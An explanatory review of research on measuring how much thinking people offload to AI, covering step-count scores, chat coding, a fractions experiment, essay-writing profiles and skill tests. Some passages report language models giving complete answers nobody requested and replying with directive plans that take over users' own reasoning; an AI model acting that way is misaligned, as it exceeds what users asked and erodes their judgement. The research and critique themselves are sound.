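Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of their participants to rate whether each of five replacements from their own sessions was a reasonable way to reach the same result, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Over 85% of the ratings were 3 or higher, which the paper counts as plausible. But 3 is neutral, and a little over 60% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which indicate agreement. A participant could also agree that a method was reasonable while thinking that the model had listed twice as many steps as necessary.

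The researchers also generated 20 counterfactual workflows for four short software tasks from Wang and colleagues' dataset. Using software that compares the meaning of texts, they found that these workflows were more similar to people's real workflows for the same task than to real workflows for the other tasks (p ≈ 10⁻⁶). This shows that the model's steps are about the right subject, but an estimate with far too many steps could pass the same test.

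The sensitivity test replaced some AI-assisted steps in the recorded workflows with manual alternatives, as if the developers had used AI less. The mean score fell by 6.9% when 5% of the AI-assisted steps were replaced, by 9.0% at 10%, and by 12.9% at 20%. A fall is almost guaranteed because the replacement makes the recorded workflow longer and leaves the counterfactual one unchanged. If all the estimates stayed fixed, replacing 20% of the AI-assisted steps at random should lower the average score by about 20%, which is more than the reported 12.9%.

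To test whether the scores were stable, they were recalculated with different settings for how much the model reasons, with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and after rewording 20% of the steps. The spread of scores and the averages hardly changed, so the result does not depend on one wording or run. However, a model that consistently overestimates the work people would need could also produce stable scores.

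A better test would compare the estimates with work that people did without AI. Two studies come closer, although they estimate time instead of steps. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long 1,000 software tasks would take from their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, because the model had far less information about the projects than the developers did. But it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If language models' estimates of steps have the same bias, the offloading score will overstate small requests and understate large ones.

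METR compared its model's estimates with 34 estimates by staff members. The two usually differed by no more than a factor of two or three, and the model's estimate was higher in most cases. An error of that size matters a great deal for the claim that a particular person offloaded 44% of their work, but it would matter less in a comparison between two groups if it affected both equally.

METR also found that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member said they would have skipped 3.5 out of 8 code changes, which made up about 47% of the estimated time all the changes would have taken without AI. The offloading score assumes that the person would have pursued every goal without the AI. If someone asks a chatbot for an animated menu but would otherwise have settled for a plain one, the score counts the animation as saved work.

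### The experiment with 40 developers

Offloading has no accepted true value to check the score against, so Padmakumar and colleagues created two groups that they expected to differ. They recruited 40 experienced freelance developers and gave half of them one hour and the other half four hours to build a small web application. Each developer built one of four: a timer with breaks, a recipe finder, a board for arranging pictures, or a project planner. Everyone could use any AI tools they liked, and the researchers expected the developers with less time to rely on AI more.

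The mean offloading score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). If the time limit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 2% of such experiments. The one-hour group's mean was higher for all four applications, although only five people per group worked on each. The paper reports a 43% increase, but the increase calculated from the two means is 46%.

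The labels, which do not depend on how many replacement steps the model wrote, show a similar pattern. Requests to carry out work made up 38.5% of interactions with the AI in the one-hour group and 29.6% in the four-hour group. Developers reused the reply directly in 25.6% of interactions in the one-hour group and 11.9% in the four-hour group. The four-hour group used the AI more for planning and rejected its replies more often.

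The groups did not differ statistically significantly on any of the older measures, which were the number of interactions with the AI, the fraction of time spent on it, the fraction of code that came from it, and a NASA-TLX question about mental demand. The fraction of code came closest, at 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the other (p = 0.072), but it varied so much between people that the difference could be due to chance.

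A significant result for one measure and a non-significant result for another do not show that the first is better. Padmakumar and colleagues also compare the measures by their correlation with group membership, which was 0.37 for the offloading score and 0.17 for the fraction of code. With 40 people, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.07 to 0.61 and about −0.15 to 0.46, so they overlap widely. The correlation of 0.17 also does not match the reported p-value of 0.072, which for two groups of 20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. That would put the fraction of code much closer to the offloading score.

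The share of AI-assisted steps did differ between the groups, at 16.4% of the average developer's workflow in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). The paper reports this as background and leaves it out of the comparison with the older measures. Calculating the share requires a recording and a list of steps, but no estimate of what anyone would have done without AI.

### Does time pressure make people rely on AI?

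The experiment supports the score only if the one-hour group relied on AI more. Padmakumar and colleagues cite earlier research on time pressure, but much of it concerns quick decisions, and its findings are more mixed than the researchers suggest.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw a facial recognition system's decision and then answered again. The system's advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a similar but not statistically significant pattern, perhaps because the faces were too easy to match.

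In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues used logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Their first experiment had mixed results. In the second, with 316 people, time pressure increased overreliance when people saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer.

Haduong and Smith (2024) report still more complicated results in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and sometimes paid a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. The time limit made people who also saw an AI-written explanation less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but also less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit also made people less likely to follow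 the AI's correct answers.

It is still reasonable to expect a developer with one hour to delegate more than a developer with four. But the longer limit also gives people more time for manual work. Someone might use AI for the same parts of an application under either limit and spend the extra time testing and polishing by hand. Their offloading score would be lower with four hours because the same AI work would be a smaller share of a larger job.

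### Where the difference between the groups comes from

Both groups took nearly the same number of AI-assisted steps, averaging 17 for the group with one hour and 18 for the group with four. The published means allow a rough estimate of how many steps the model added for each group. If the score is (m − n) / m, then m = n / (1 − score).

| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps (n) | 150 | 176 |
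| AI-assisted steps | 17 | 18 |
| Mean offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| Implied counterfactual steps (m) | 273 | 254 |
| Implied steps saved (m − n) | 123 | 78 |
| Steps saved per AI-assisted step | 7.2 | 4.4 |

On these figures, the main difference is that the model wrote much longer replacements for the one-hour group. If each of that group's AI-assisted steps had saved only 4.4 steps, as in the four-hour group, its score would have been about 0.33, and most of the gap would have disappeared. The longer replacements may be accurate, because developers in a hurry may have asked for larger pieces of work at a time, which the score is supposed to detect. But the evidence for this would come mainly from the model's estimates, whose lengths nobody has checked.

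Dividing a group's average number of AI steps by its average total number of steps can mislead, because it treats the group as one typical developer. For the one-hour group, this gives 17 out of 150, or 11.3%, but the mean of the developers' individual AI shares was 16.4%. Some of these developers must have had short workflows in which AI played a large part.

Starting from the individual shares gives a different answer. The number of steps saved per recorded step is score / (1 − score), or 0.82 for the one-hour group and 0.45 for the four-hour group. Dividing these by the AI shares of 16.4% and 9.7% gives 5.0 and 4.6 steps saved per AI-assisted step, almost the same for both groups. In that case, most of the gap comes from the larger share of AI-assisted steps in the one-hour group, and the model's estimates add little to a simple count of those steps.

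Both calculations are approximations, and the published averages are not enough to determine which is more accurate. The researchers could resolve this by reporting *n*, *m* and the number of AI-assisted steps for each developer.

### The link with understanding the code

Padmakumar and colleagues also checked whether people who offloaded more did worse on the questions about their own programs. A language model scored the answers against the code. The correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which is in the expected direction and slightly stronger than the −0.101 for the best of the other measures. But with 40 people, the confidence interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.17, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

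The paper then excludes the cluster of 11 developers who offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.440. Excluding the cluster was bound to make the correlation more negative, because those developers' results contradict the idea that offloading reduces understanding.

For example, if 40 people are split equally among the four combinations of high or low offloading and high or low understanding, the correlation between offloading and understanding is zero. If a researcher removes the ten people who are high on both, the correlation among the other 30 becomes −0.5.

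The people in the cluster may still have a real difference from the others. Several of them had used AI for features they did not know how to build. Four of the seven people with high offloading and poor understanding said they could have done the work themselves but used the tool from habit or to save time. Researchers would need to define the two kinds of user in advance, by their reasons for using AI, then test whether the relationship differs between them in a new sample. Until then, −0.145 is the fairer summary of this experiment.

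### The case for the measure

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They tested the score against only one influence on reliance, time pressure, and only with programmers. An average user represents many real users poorly, since an expert might need two steps where a beginner needs nine. The researchers chose an average user because a short recording contains too little information to reliably estimate one person's habits, and because they wanted a measure that works for everyone.

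Steps are an imperfect substitute for mental effort. Choosing the structure of a database and restarting a server might each count as one step. A developer may also think about a design for ten minutes without touching the keyboard, and none of that thinking appears in the recording.

Even so, the score has advantages over other measures. It does not require a right answer or planted errors, so it can detect offloading when everything the AI produces is correct. It can be used for long tasks and, in principle, with any tool that appears on the screen. Developers with higher scores also tended to feel less strongly that the finished project was their own work (a correlation of −0.37), which is some evidence that the score captures a difference people notice.

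The calculation can also be inspected. A developer can look at the nine steps that replaced a single recorded step and object that three were unnecessary, which is impossible with a single rating of mental effort. Researchers could also show how much a result depends on the model's estimates by publishing the share of AI-assisted steps next to the score and recalculating the score with replacements half as long. For the programmer with ten recorded steps, they would report an AI-assisted share of 20% and an offloading score between 0.23 and 0.44.

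## What does the conversation show about who did the thinking?

A chat transcript shows which parts of a task a person asked the AI to do. Suppose two students get stuck on the same equation. One asks what to do after moving the x terms to one side, and the other pastes in the equation and writes "solve this". Both have sent one message, but the first student still has to do the algebra. In 1981 the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall called the first kind of request *instrumental* help-seeking, in which people want to be able to do the work themselves, and the second *executive* help-seeking, in which they want somebody else to do it.

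Researchers *code* a transcript by giving each message, or each whole chat, a label from a fixed list. The labels need to describe what the person contributed, because a chatbot's long, well-organised reply can make a low-effort question look like part of a serious discussion. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), a study of students' conversations with AI, warns of this problem and also warns that a student who clicks on a platform's suggested questions can produce a long transcript with very little of their own reasoning in it.

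### Four levels of help

In August 2026, researchers at LMU Munich ran an online experiment on *answer offloading*, meaning asking an AI for the complete answer rather than guidance. Participants practised fractions with an AI assistant, and an automatic classifier sorted the help they requested on each problem into four levels. The examples below are for the problem (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, which equals 13/18.

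| Level | What the person asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | No help with the problem | |
| Guided help | A method, a next step, or a check of working they have shown | "How do I divide fractions?" |
| Intermediate result | A number on the way to the answer | "What is 1/2 ÷ 3/5?" |
| Complete answer | The value of the whole expression | "What's the answer?" |

The classifier has two stages. First, a conventional program finds every number in the chat, converts it to an exact fraction, and compares it with the problem's answer and intermediate values. It also records who stated each number first. For example, the assistant has done a step if it writes 5/6 before the participant does, but has only confirmed the participant's result if it repeats their 5/6. A language model then uses the chat and this record to assign a level to each request. It labels the assistant's replies separately,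 since an assistant may give away more than the person asked for. The level for the whole problem is the highest one the participant requested.

Taking the highest level makes the measure simple but coarse. Someone who asks for the answer after a long struggle counts the same as someone who asks immediately. The rules also treat a bare guess at the final answer as a request for the complete answer, probably to catch people who try to get the answer by guessing. But the classifier cannot distinguish a guess from an answer worked out on paper, so a participant who solves the whole problem in a notebook and types "is it 13/18?" gets the same label as one who has done nothing. Typing out the working would have lowered the label to guided help.

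The record of who stated what is useful in other cases. One participant asked the assistant to multiply 18 by 21 and then to simplify 140/378. The second reply, 10/27, was the answer to the problem, but the classifier recorded it as only an intermediate result. This seems right, because the participant had already worked out 140/378 and was using the assistant as a calculator.

The researchers developed the classifier on 198 synthetic dialogues and tested it on another 198 held-out ones. It gave the intended label every time. An error rate above about 1.5% would therefore be unlikely if the test dialogues were a random sample of those the classifier would be used on, but they were not real conversations. The researchers describe no similar test on the 3,969 messages that participants sent. The synthetic test shows that the classifier follows its rules on the kinds of message its designers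 thought of, but participants wrote things like "this is too tough!" and "then the 1/3 bit?", which are harder to classify. Even the programmers who labelled coding steps for Padmakumar and colleagues agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

Fractions are also unusually easy to code, because each step produces a number. With prose, researchers have to compare ideas. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for reviews of academic papers that a language model generated from a human's review. A second model labels each generated sentence "Human", "Hybrid" or "AI", depending on whether its core idea follows fully, partly or not at all from what the human wrote. Researchers could adapt this test to a chat by checking whether each idea in a finished essay follows from something the user wrote before the AI mentioned it. The results would be less certain than with fractions, because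 people can disagree about whether one idea follows from another.

### The fractions experiment

The experiment involved 704 adults living in the United Kingdom. They worked through ten practice problems, saw the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. One practised without AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request. Of those four, one had only the assistant, one also received feedback, one also had a reward scheme, and one had both.

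The feedback was meant to encourage *metacognition*, which is judging and steering one's own thinking. After each problem, a language model wrote a short note about how the participant had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something they might notice about their own understanding. The researchers instructed the model never to recommend using the assistant less, because they wanted to learn what people would choose after seeing their own behaviour, not whether they would follow advice.

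Under the reward scheme, a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. Because the feedback and rewards took effect after the first problem, the researchers measured answer offloading on the other nine.

| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the answer (mean) | People who asked for an answer at least once | Unaided test score (mean) |
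|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 39.4% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 38.2% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 41.3% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 33.1% | 64% |

The AI-only group scored 2.6 percentage points lower than the group without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 10.3 points lower to 5.1 points higher). The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that access to the assistant harmed learning, but it does not rule out moderate harm.

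The difference may be small partly because about 60% of the AI-only group never asked for a complete answer, and almost a third never used the assistant at all. If answer offloading lowered the scores of the other 40% by ten points each, the group's average would fall by only about four points, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The result also depends on the assistant's design. During development, the language model tended to give complete answers that nobody had requested, so the researchers wrote detailed instructions to prevent this. People using an ordinary chatbot might get many more complete answers.

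Feedback reduced answer offloading. Participants with feedback asked for the answer on about 11.5% of problems, and those without it on about 16.5%. For a given participant and problem, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the answer (odds ratio 0.47), where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This reduction looks larger than the change in the averages because the statistical model allows for very large differences between people.

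On the unaided test, feedback raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.51, or about 5 percentage points. Both effects were significant in preregistered one-sided tests. But the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for offloading and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, and a ratio of 1 means no effect, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

These ratios compare the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that did not, including the reward-only group, which had the lowest test score of any group. The feedback-only group scored 67%, close to the 65% scored by the group without AI. Feedback may have prevented some harm from using the assistant, but there is little sign that it made people better at fractions than practising without AI.

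Feedback seems mainly to have made people less likely to ask for one answer after another. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 55.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people without it.

The rewards had no significant effect on answer offloading (odds ratio 0.66, interval 0.31 to 1.40) or on the unaided test (0.76, interval 0.50 to 1.18), but they did make people use the assistant less. The reward-only group asked for help on 77% as many problems as the AI-only group, while the feedback-only group asked on 87% as many. The transcripts show that when people in the reward-only group did use the assistant, they asked for the complete answer on 62.8% of those problems, compared with 51.2% in the feedback-only group. Measuring only usage would hide this difference and make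 the rewards look more effective than the feedback.

Rewards can also change how people word their requests. One participant asked for help "in the right direction so i easily earn 5 points". When the label on a request affects someone's score, they have a reason to make the request look smaller than it is.

Across all four AI groups, people who asked for more answers did worse on the test. Each 10-percentage-point increase in answer offloading was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right, after adjustment for people's confidence before they started. Weaker students may have asked for answers more often, and the adjustment can't rule this out because confidence is only a rough guide to ability and the experiment did not include a fractions test before the practice.

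### The number of prompts and their content

Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, asked 97 university students to combine two opposing academic texts into one essay. The students worked in a laboratory with a ChatGPT-based tool and sent it 564 prompts. The researchers grouped the students in two ways, by how many prompts they sent and by what the prompts asked for. Both groupings also used the students' scores on a test of prior knowledge.

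A researcher labelled the content of each prompt in two ways. A prompt was *active* if the student directed the work in some way, for example by asking whether their own summary of a text was right, and *passive* if they left the work to the AI, as in "Create an outline". It was *local* if it concerned a word, sentence or paragraph, and *global* if it concerned a whole text or the essay. The researchers checked these labels against those of three AI agents. Cohen's kappa was 0.64 for active or passive and 0.61 for local or global. Many prompts were therefore open to more than one reading.

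The seven users in the group that sent the most prompts averaged 25 each and wrote only 2% of their essays' sentences themselves. The two groups that sent the fewest prompts wrote about 80% of theirs. But the groups did not differ significantly in how actively they directed the AI.

Grouping by content gave five profiles:

| Profile | Students | Prompts (mean) | Active prompts | Share of essay written by student |
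|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| No AI | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

The clarifiers mostly asked about unfamiliar words and concepts. The comprehension offloaders relied on the AI to summarize the texts and find information in them. The full offloaders usually asked for work on whole texts without saying how to do it, while the strategic offloaders gave more specific instructions about structure and wording.

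Two of these names are questionable. The "strategic" students wrote far less of their essays than the "full" offloaders, and almost two thirds of their prompts were passive. A rough calculation from the averages gives about eight passive prompts per strategic offloader and five per full offloader. The strategic students therefore gave the AI more undirected work, even though they also gave it more direction. A prompt can count as "active" just for telling the AI to move the last paragraph to the beginning.

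The authorship figures could understate how much text came from the AI. The researchers identified AI-written text by looking for runs of five words that matched the AI's replies, so a paragraph that a student had carefully reworded could count as the student's own.

Poquet and colleagues recommend combining the number and content of prompts. This is sensible because, in their data, the number of prompts helped identify who wrote the sentences, and the content helped identify who directed the work. They did not examine whether either measure was related to what students learned, and some of their groups are very small.

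### From the chat to the submitted work

Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, tested whether a close resemblance between a student's work and an AI's output is evidence that the student did not think. They compared the chats and homework of 23 first-year students on a linear algebra course at a teacher education college in Israel. The students used chatbots of their choice for three homework tasks, then submitted their solutions and screenshots of the chats, which gave the researchers 59 chats with 429 mathematical prompts.

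Students asked the AI to explain something in about 43% of the prompts, to check their idea in 28%, and to solve a problem in 26%. In a few prompts, they asked it to continue a solution they had started, and they told it that its mathematics was wrong in only four. A second researcher coded a sample of the prompts and agreed with the first on 87% of them.

In 53 of the 59 cases, the student submitted the AI's solution unchanged or with minor revisions. This was almost as common when the student had seemed to do a lot of thinking in the chat. In 17 chats the students mainly asked for solutions, and 16 of their submissions stayed close to the AI's text. In another 30 they mainly asked for explanations or checks, and 27 of those submissions did too. One student, called Hanna in the study, asked about two unfamiliar terms and had the AI check her conjecture before she asked for the solution.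 Her submission was nearly the same as the AI's solution and contained no sign of that earlier work.

How much a student offloads in the chat may therefore differ from how much they offload in the submission. For example, a student may work through the mathematics and leave only the writing to the AI. Copying without any changes was more informative, because it followed 9 of the 17 chats in which students mainly asked for solutions and at most one in five chats of any other type.

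However, a student who asks for an explanation may still be offloading the work. In the third task, the teacher gave students a complete proof and asked them to explain each step, so asking a chatbot to explain a step handed over the assigned work. The same request would have been instrumental help in the first task, where students had to find a proof or counterexample themselves. Some of the 30 chats that look like independent work may involve this kind of offloading. Coders need to know what students were meant to practise to judge what a request offloads.

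The students also knew that their teacher would read the chats, which may have encouraged them to ask more thoughtful questions. Of the 15 students who completed all three tasks, 10 changed the kind of request they made most often from one task to another. One transcript is therefore weak evidence about a student's general habits, although the changes may partly reflect the different tasks.

### Replies that take over the user's thinking

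An AI can also take over thinking that the user never asked it to do. Someone who describes an argument with their sister may want to work out how they feel, but receive a five-step plan for ending the dispute. Researchers have to code the AI's replies to detect this.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations about mental health. Its Cognitive Atrophy Bench uses 1,576 real counselling conversations. The researchers gave the clients' messages to five language models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 42,230 replies. Trained reviewers from clinical and counselling programmes rated a sample of the replies on 20 attributes that clinical psychology experts had developed. The reviewers agreed with the experts' ratings 78.8% of the time.

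Five of the attributes describe the client's message and the other 15 describe the reply. The researchers convert the reply ratings into numbers from 0 to 1 and average them within four groups:

Atrophy Risk Index = (D + E + R + F) / 4

D covers patterns that may encourage dependence, such as solving the problem for the user, making recommendations and sounding certain. E covers how well the reply matches the user's feelings and language, R covers its style and sensitivity, and F counts five warning flags. Claude's scores for single messages were 0.80, 0.43, 0.27 and 0.58, which gives an index of 0.52, the lowest of the five models. GPT had the highest, at 0.61.

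D is more useful than the index for judging who did the thinking. All five models scored at least 0.80 on D for single messages, so their replies were very directive even where the overall index is moderate. The index also rises when a reply misjudges the user's feelings, which may be a serious fault but does not mean the AI made a decision for the user.

As longer conversations went on, the models asked fewer open questions, and some gave more direct advice. According to the paper's introduction, all five models drifted this way, but according to its results section, Llama stayed close to where it started. Conversations may also naturally move from understanding a problem to acting on it. Ratings of the human counsellors in the same transcripts would help show how much of the change is specific to AI.

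The clients in these transcripts were talking to human counsellors and never saw the models' replies, so the benchmark cannot show whether anyone followed the advice or stopped thinking about the problem. Badawi and colleagues state that they measure patterns in replies, not changes in users. Badawi and Dolatabadi write in their plain-language summary, *When AI helps too much* (2026), that they are not diagnosing users or claiming that one conversation causes harm. "Atrophy" is a misleading name for such a measure because the word usually means that something has already wasted away.

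### Handing over personal judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed both sides of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that the AI would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Language models coded the conversations so that the researchers could study them without reading each one.

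Two of their scales rate how much a user hands over to the AI, using four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For value judgements, "none" means the AI helps users clarify their own values, and "severe" means users systematically leave moral questions to it. For actions, "none" means users make their own decisions, and "severe" means they delegate many decisions in different parts of their lives. In the clearest cases of delegated action, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, received a complete message, and appeared to send it word for word.

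Severe cases were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations on each of these two scales. The rate was highest on the third scale, for distorted beliefs, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

These rates are a poor measure of how much people offload in general. The scale for actions rates help with low-stakes or technical tasks as "none", so a programmer who has Claude write an entire application may get the lowest rating. Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

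More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is less reassuring than it first appears. On a four-level scale, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation the human did not rate "severe". The share of exact matches would be more informative, especially for the moderate and severe levels.

Another problem is that the scales describe habits, but the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time. A user who delegates thirty decisions in one long chat may be rated severe, while someone who delegates the same decisions across thirty separate chats may be rated mild in each.

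The researchers call their measure "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterwards. They found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, for example when a user returned to say they regretted sending a message the AI had written. Most people who regret such a message have no reason to tell the chatbot, so the true rate is probably higher. User satisfaction is also an unreliable warning sign, because in a separate set of user-rated chats, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average.

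### Thinking outside the chat

Kontorovich and Wallach point out that a prompt does not record the person's goal or their reasoning between messages. A student who asks what a symmetric matrix is may be trying to understand the problem, following the teacher's instructions, or collecting text for the assignment. The chats also don't show whether students used a textbook or asked a classmate. Like screen recordings, they don't capture silent reading.

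These gaps can make offloading look larger or smaller than it was. Work on paper makes a person seem more dependent on the AI than they are, as with the participant who types only a final answer for checking. Using a second chatbot has the opposite effect, because someone can get the solution there and then ask the first one a few intelligent questions about it. A screen recording would show the second chatbot if it was on the same computer, but it would not show work on paper.

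Researchers can recover some of the thinking that a conversation leaves out by observing people more closely. *Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback* (2025) describes a study in which students thought aloud while writing programs in an editor with AI-generated feedback, and eye-tracking recorded which parts of the feedback they looked at. Eye-tracking can show that a student never looked at an explanation, and what students say can show that they misunderstood one. But looking at an explanation is not the same as understanding it, and thinking aloud may change how people work. A student who would normally paste in the AI's code without thinking may start to think about it because a researcher is listening.

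## What does taking the AI away at the end of a session reveal?

To find out what people lose by offloading, researchers can take the AI away and test them. In the usual design, they randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone without it in the same sitting. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in ability and motivation. If their test scores differ by more than chance would explain, something about practising with the AI caused the difference.

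A final test without the AI is necessary because people can do well during practice while learning very little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that psychologists have long distinguished performance from learning for this reason. The distinction matters more when an AI supplies correct answers, since someone who copies every answer gets a perfect practice score.

The test measures a consequence of offloading, not the amount. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot for the answer to every fraction problem because she is bored, then solves the whole test easily. A man who last did fractions at school asks for no help and gets most of the test wrong. Their scores would wrongly suggest that he offloaded more than she did. Individual scores mostly reflect what people could already do, so only the difference between the groups is evidence of the AI's effect.

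Even that difference is a poor guide to the amount of offloading, because an AI that can do more of the task does not necessarily lower unaided scores more. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During 20 minutes of practice, one group could ask a simulated AI to reveal the positions of three objects, a second could ask for one, and a third had no AI. On the unaided test, the group that could get three positions did about as well as the group without AI. The group that could get only one did somewhat worse, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.08).

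### Ten minutes with an AI that gives answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 1,222 participants recruited online across three experiments. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes, so participants had the AI for roughly ten. The AI was based on GPT-5 and appeared in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave it each problem's solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer.

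Each experiment ended with three problems on which no participant could use AI. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers told them that their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Test problems solved (AI / no AI) | Test problems skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
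| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap but the weakest design. Participants did 12 practice problems, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three or failed an attention check. But people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

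This could account for the whole gap. If the researchers had also removed 26% of the AI group, and the extra people removed had all solved none of the test problems, the group's average would have risen to about 75%, matching the other group's. That is the worst case, but it means the first experiment is not good evidence for a 17-point effect.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. This time the exclusions removed about 12% of each group. The gap in test scores shrank to 6 percentage points but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group scored 78% and the other group 85%.

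In the third experiment, participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would respond to the other. They had the AI for five questions. The 13-point gap on the test was significant (p = 0.007), and so was the difference in skipping. But few people skipped anything. The percentages correspond to about 20 skipped questions out of 255 in the AI group and two or three out of 249 in the other group.

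The gaps are equivalent to 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* gives a figure of 0.42 for these trials. That matches the small reading experiment but is twice the effect in the second experiment, which was the largest and had the best controls for fractions. The gap was even smaller in the LMU Munich fractions experiment, where the assistant gave hints by default.

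### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin used the same design for a skill that people might learn at work. Their 52 participants all used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. According to Anthropic, the researchers told participants that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

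The quiz had 14 questions about the ideas behind Trio, what code does, and how to find errors in it. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% for people who had used AI and 67% for those who hadn't. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

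The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time. The group without AI did better on the quiz even though those four had not completed the work it covered.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI had run into three errors while programming, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, and some of these errors involved the same ideas as the quiz. Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing errors taught people how to find them. This explanation is plausible, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, and testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies the number of errors.

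Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies showed that participants in online experiments of this kind may use AI even when told not to. In the first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use other tools and on requiring answers as fractions to discourage calculators. If some people in their group without AI used a chatbot throughout, including on the test, the measured gap would be too large. If they used it only during practice, the gap would probably be too small.

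### AI at the start or the end of a task

People can also use AI for only part of a task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. A company had polluted the water and was offering to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or unreliable, and wrote an essay on whether the city should accept the offer.

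The researchers randomly assigned people to have either 10 or 30 minutes, and to have access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Their essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

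| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
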